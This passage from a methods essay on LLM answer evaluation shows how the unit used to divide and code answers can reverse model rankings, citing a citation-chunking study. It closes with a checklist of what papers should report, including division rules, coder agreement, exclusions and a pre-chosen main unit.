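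The clearest reversal of a model ranking comes from *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers divided documents into chunks of 1 to 32 sentences and had models cite the chunks that supported their answers. They compared chunk sizes only among statements that cited similar amounts of text. With two-sentence chunks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.536 for citation quality, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.398) and a 120-billion-parameter GPT model (0.393). With four-sentence chunks, both larger models scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter model.

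The chunk size affected what the models cited as well as how the researchers scored it, so this study differs from one that recodes finished answers. The scoring is also more lenient for large chunks, because a chunk counts as relevant if any part of it is. Neither this study nor the two before it coded value trade-offs in model answers. The three studies show that results can depend on the unit, but not how often changing the unit would reverse the ranking of two values.

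### What a paper should report

Readers should be able to repeat how the answers were divided and coded, and to see whether the main result depends on those steps, even when a model carries them out. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) holds model coders to the same standards as human ones and notes that each stage of a procedure adds its own variation. If one model divides the answers and another codes them, a study should therefore describe and test both.

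| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Division rule | Who or what divided the answers; how the rule treats headings, lists, tables and summaries; units per answer and words per answer for each model |
| Context unit | What coders read with each unit, and whether they had seen the final advice |
| Manual | The full version that coders used, including the rule for combining codes into a result for an answer |
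| Boundary agreement | The exact coefficient, its confidence interval, and the number of coders and answers; or a statement that a program set the boundaries |
| Code agreement | Alpha for each decision, separately for pairs of people and for people compared with the model, with the counts for rare codes |
| Exclusions | The number of answers and units left out for each model, with reasons such as refusal, no conflict or unclear wording |
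| Second unit | The value and model rankings under at least one other unit, the share of answers whose result changed, and the results of any rewriting test |

Exclusions can affect the comparison of units. If coders leave out 10 answers as unclear in the sentence coding and 40 in the whole-answer coding, the rankings could differ because they cover different answers. Zilinskas and colleagues faced this problem when about 10,000 votes lacked the language measures needed for their fuller adjustment. They recalculated the formatting adjustment on the remaining votes before comparing the two adjustments. Researchers who compare units should likewise calculate both rankings using only the answers they could code with both units.

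The paper should also say which unit the researcher chose as the main one before seeing the results. Someone who tries three units and reports the most striking ranking can find a difference between models that comes only from the choice of unit. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side, partly because comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. Results under two units should likewise be published side by side, because a difference between them doesn't by itself show which unit is right.
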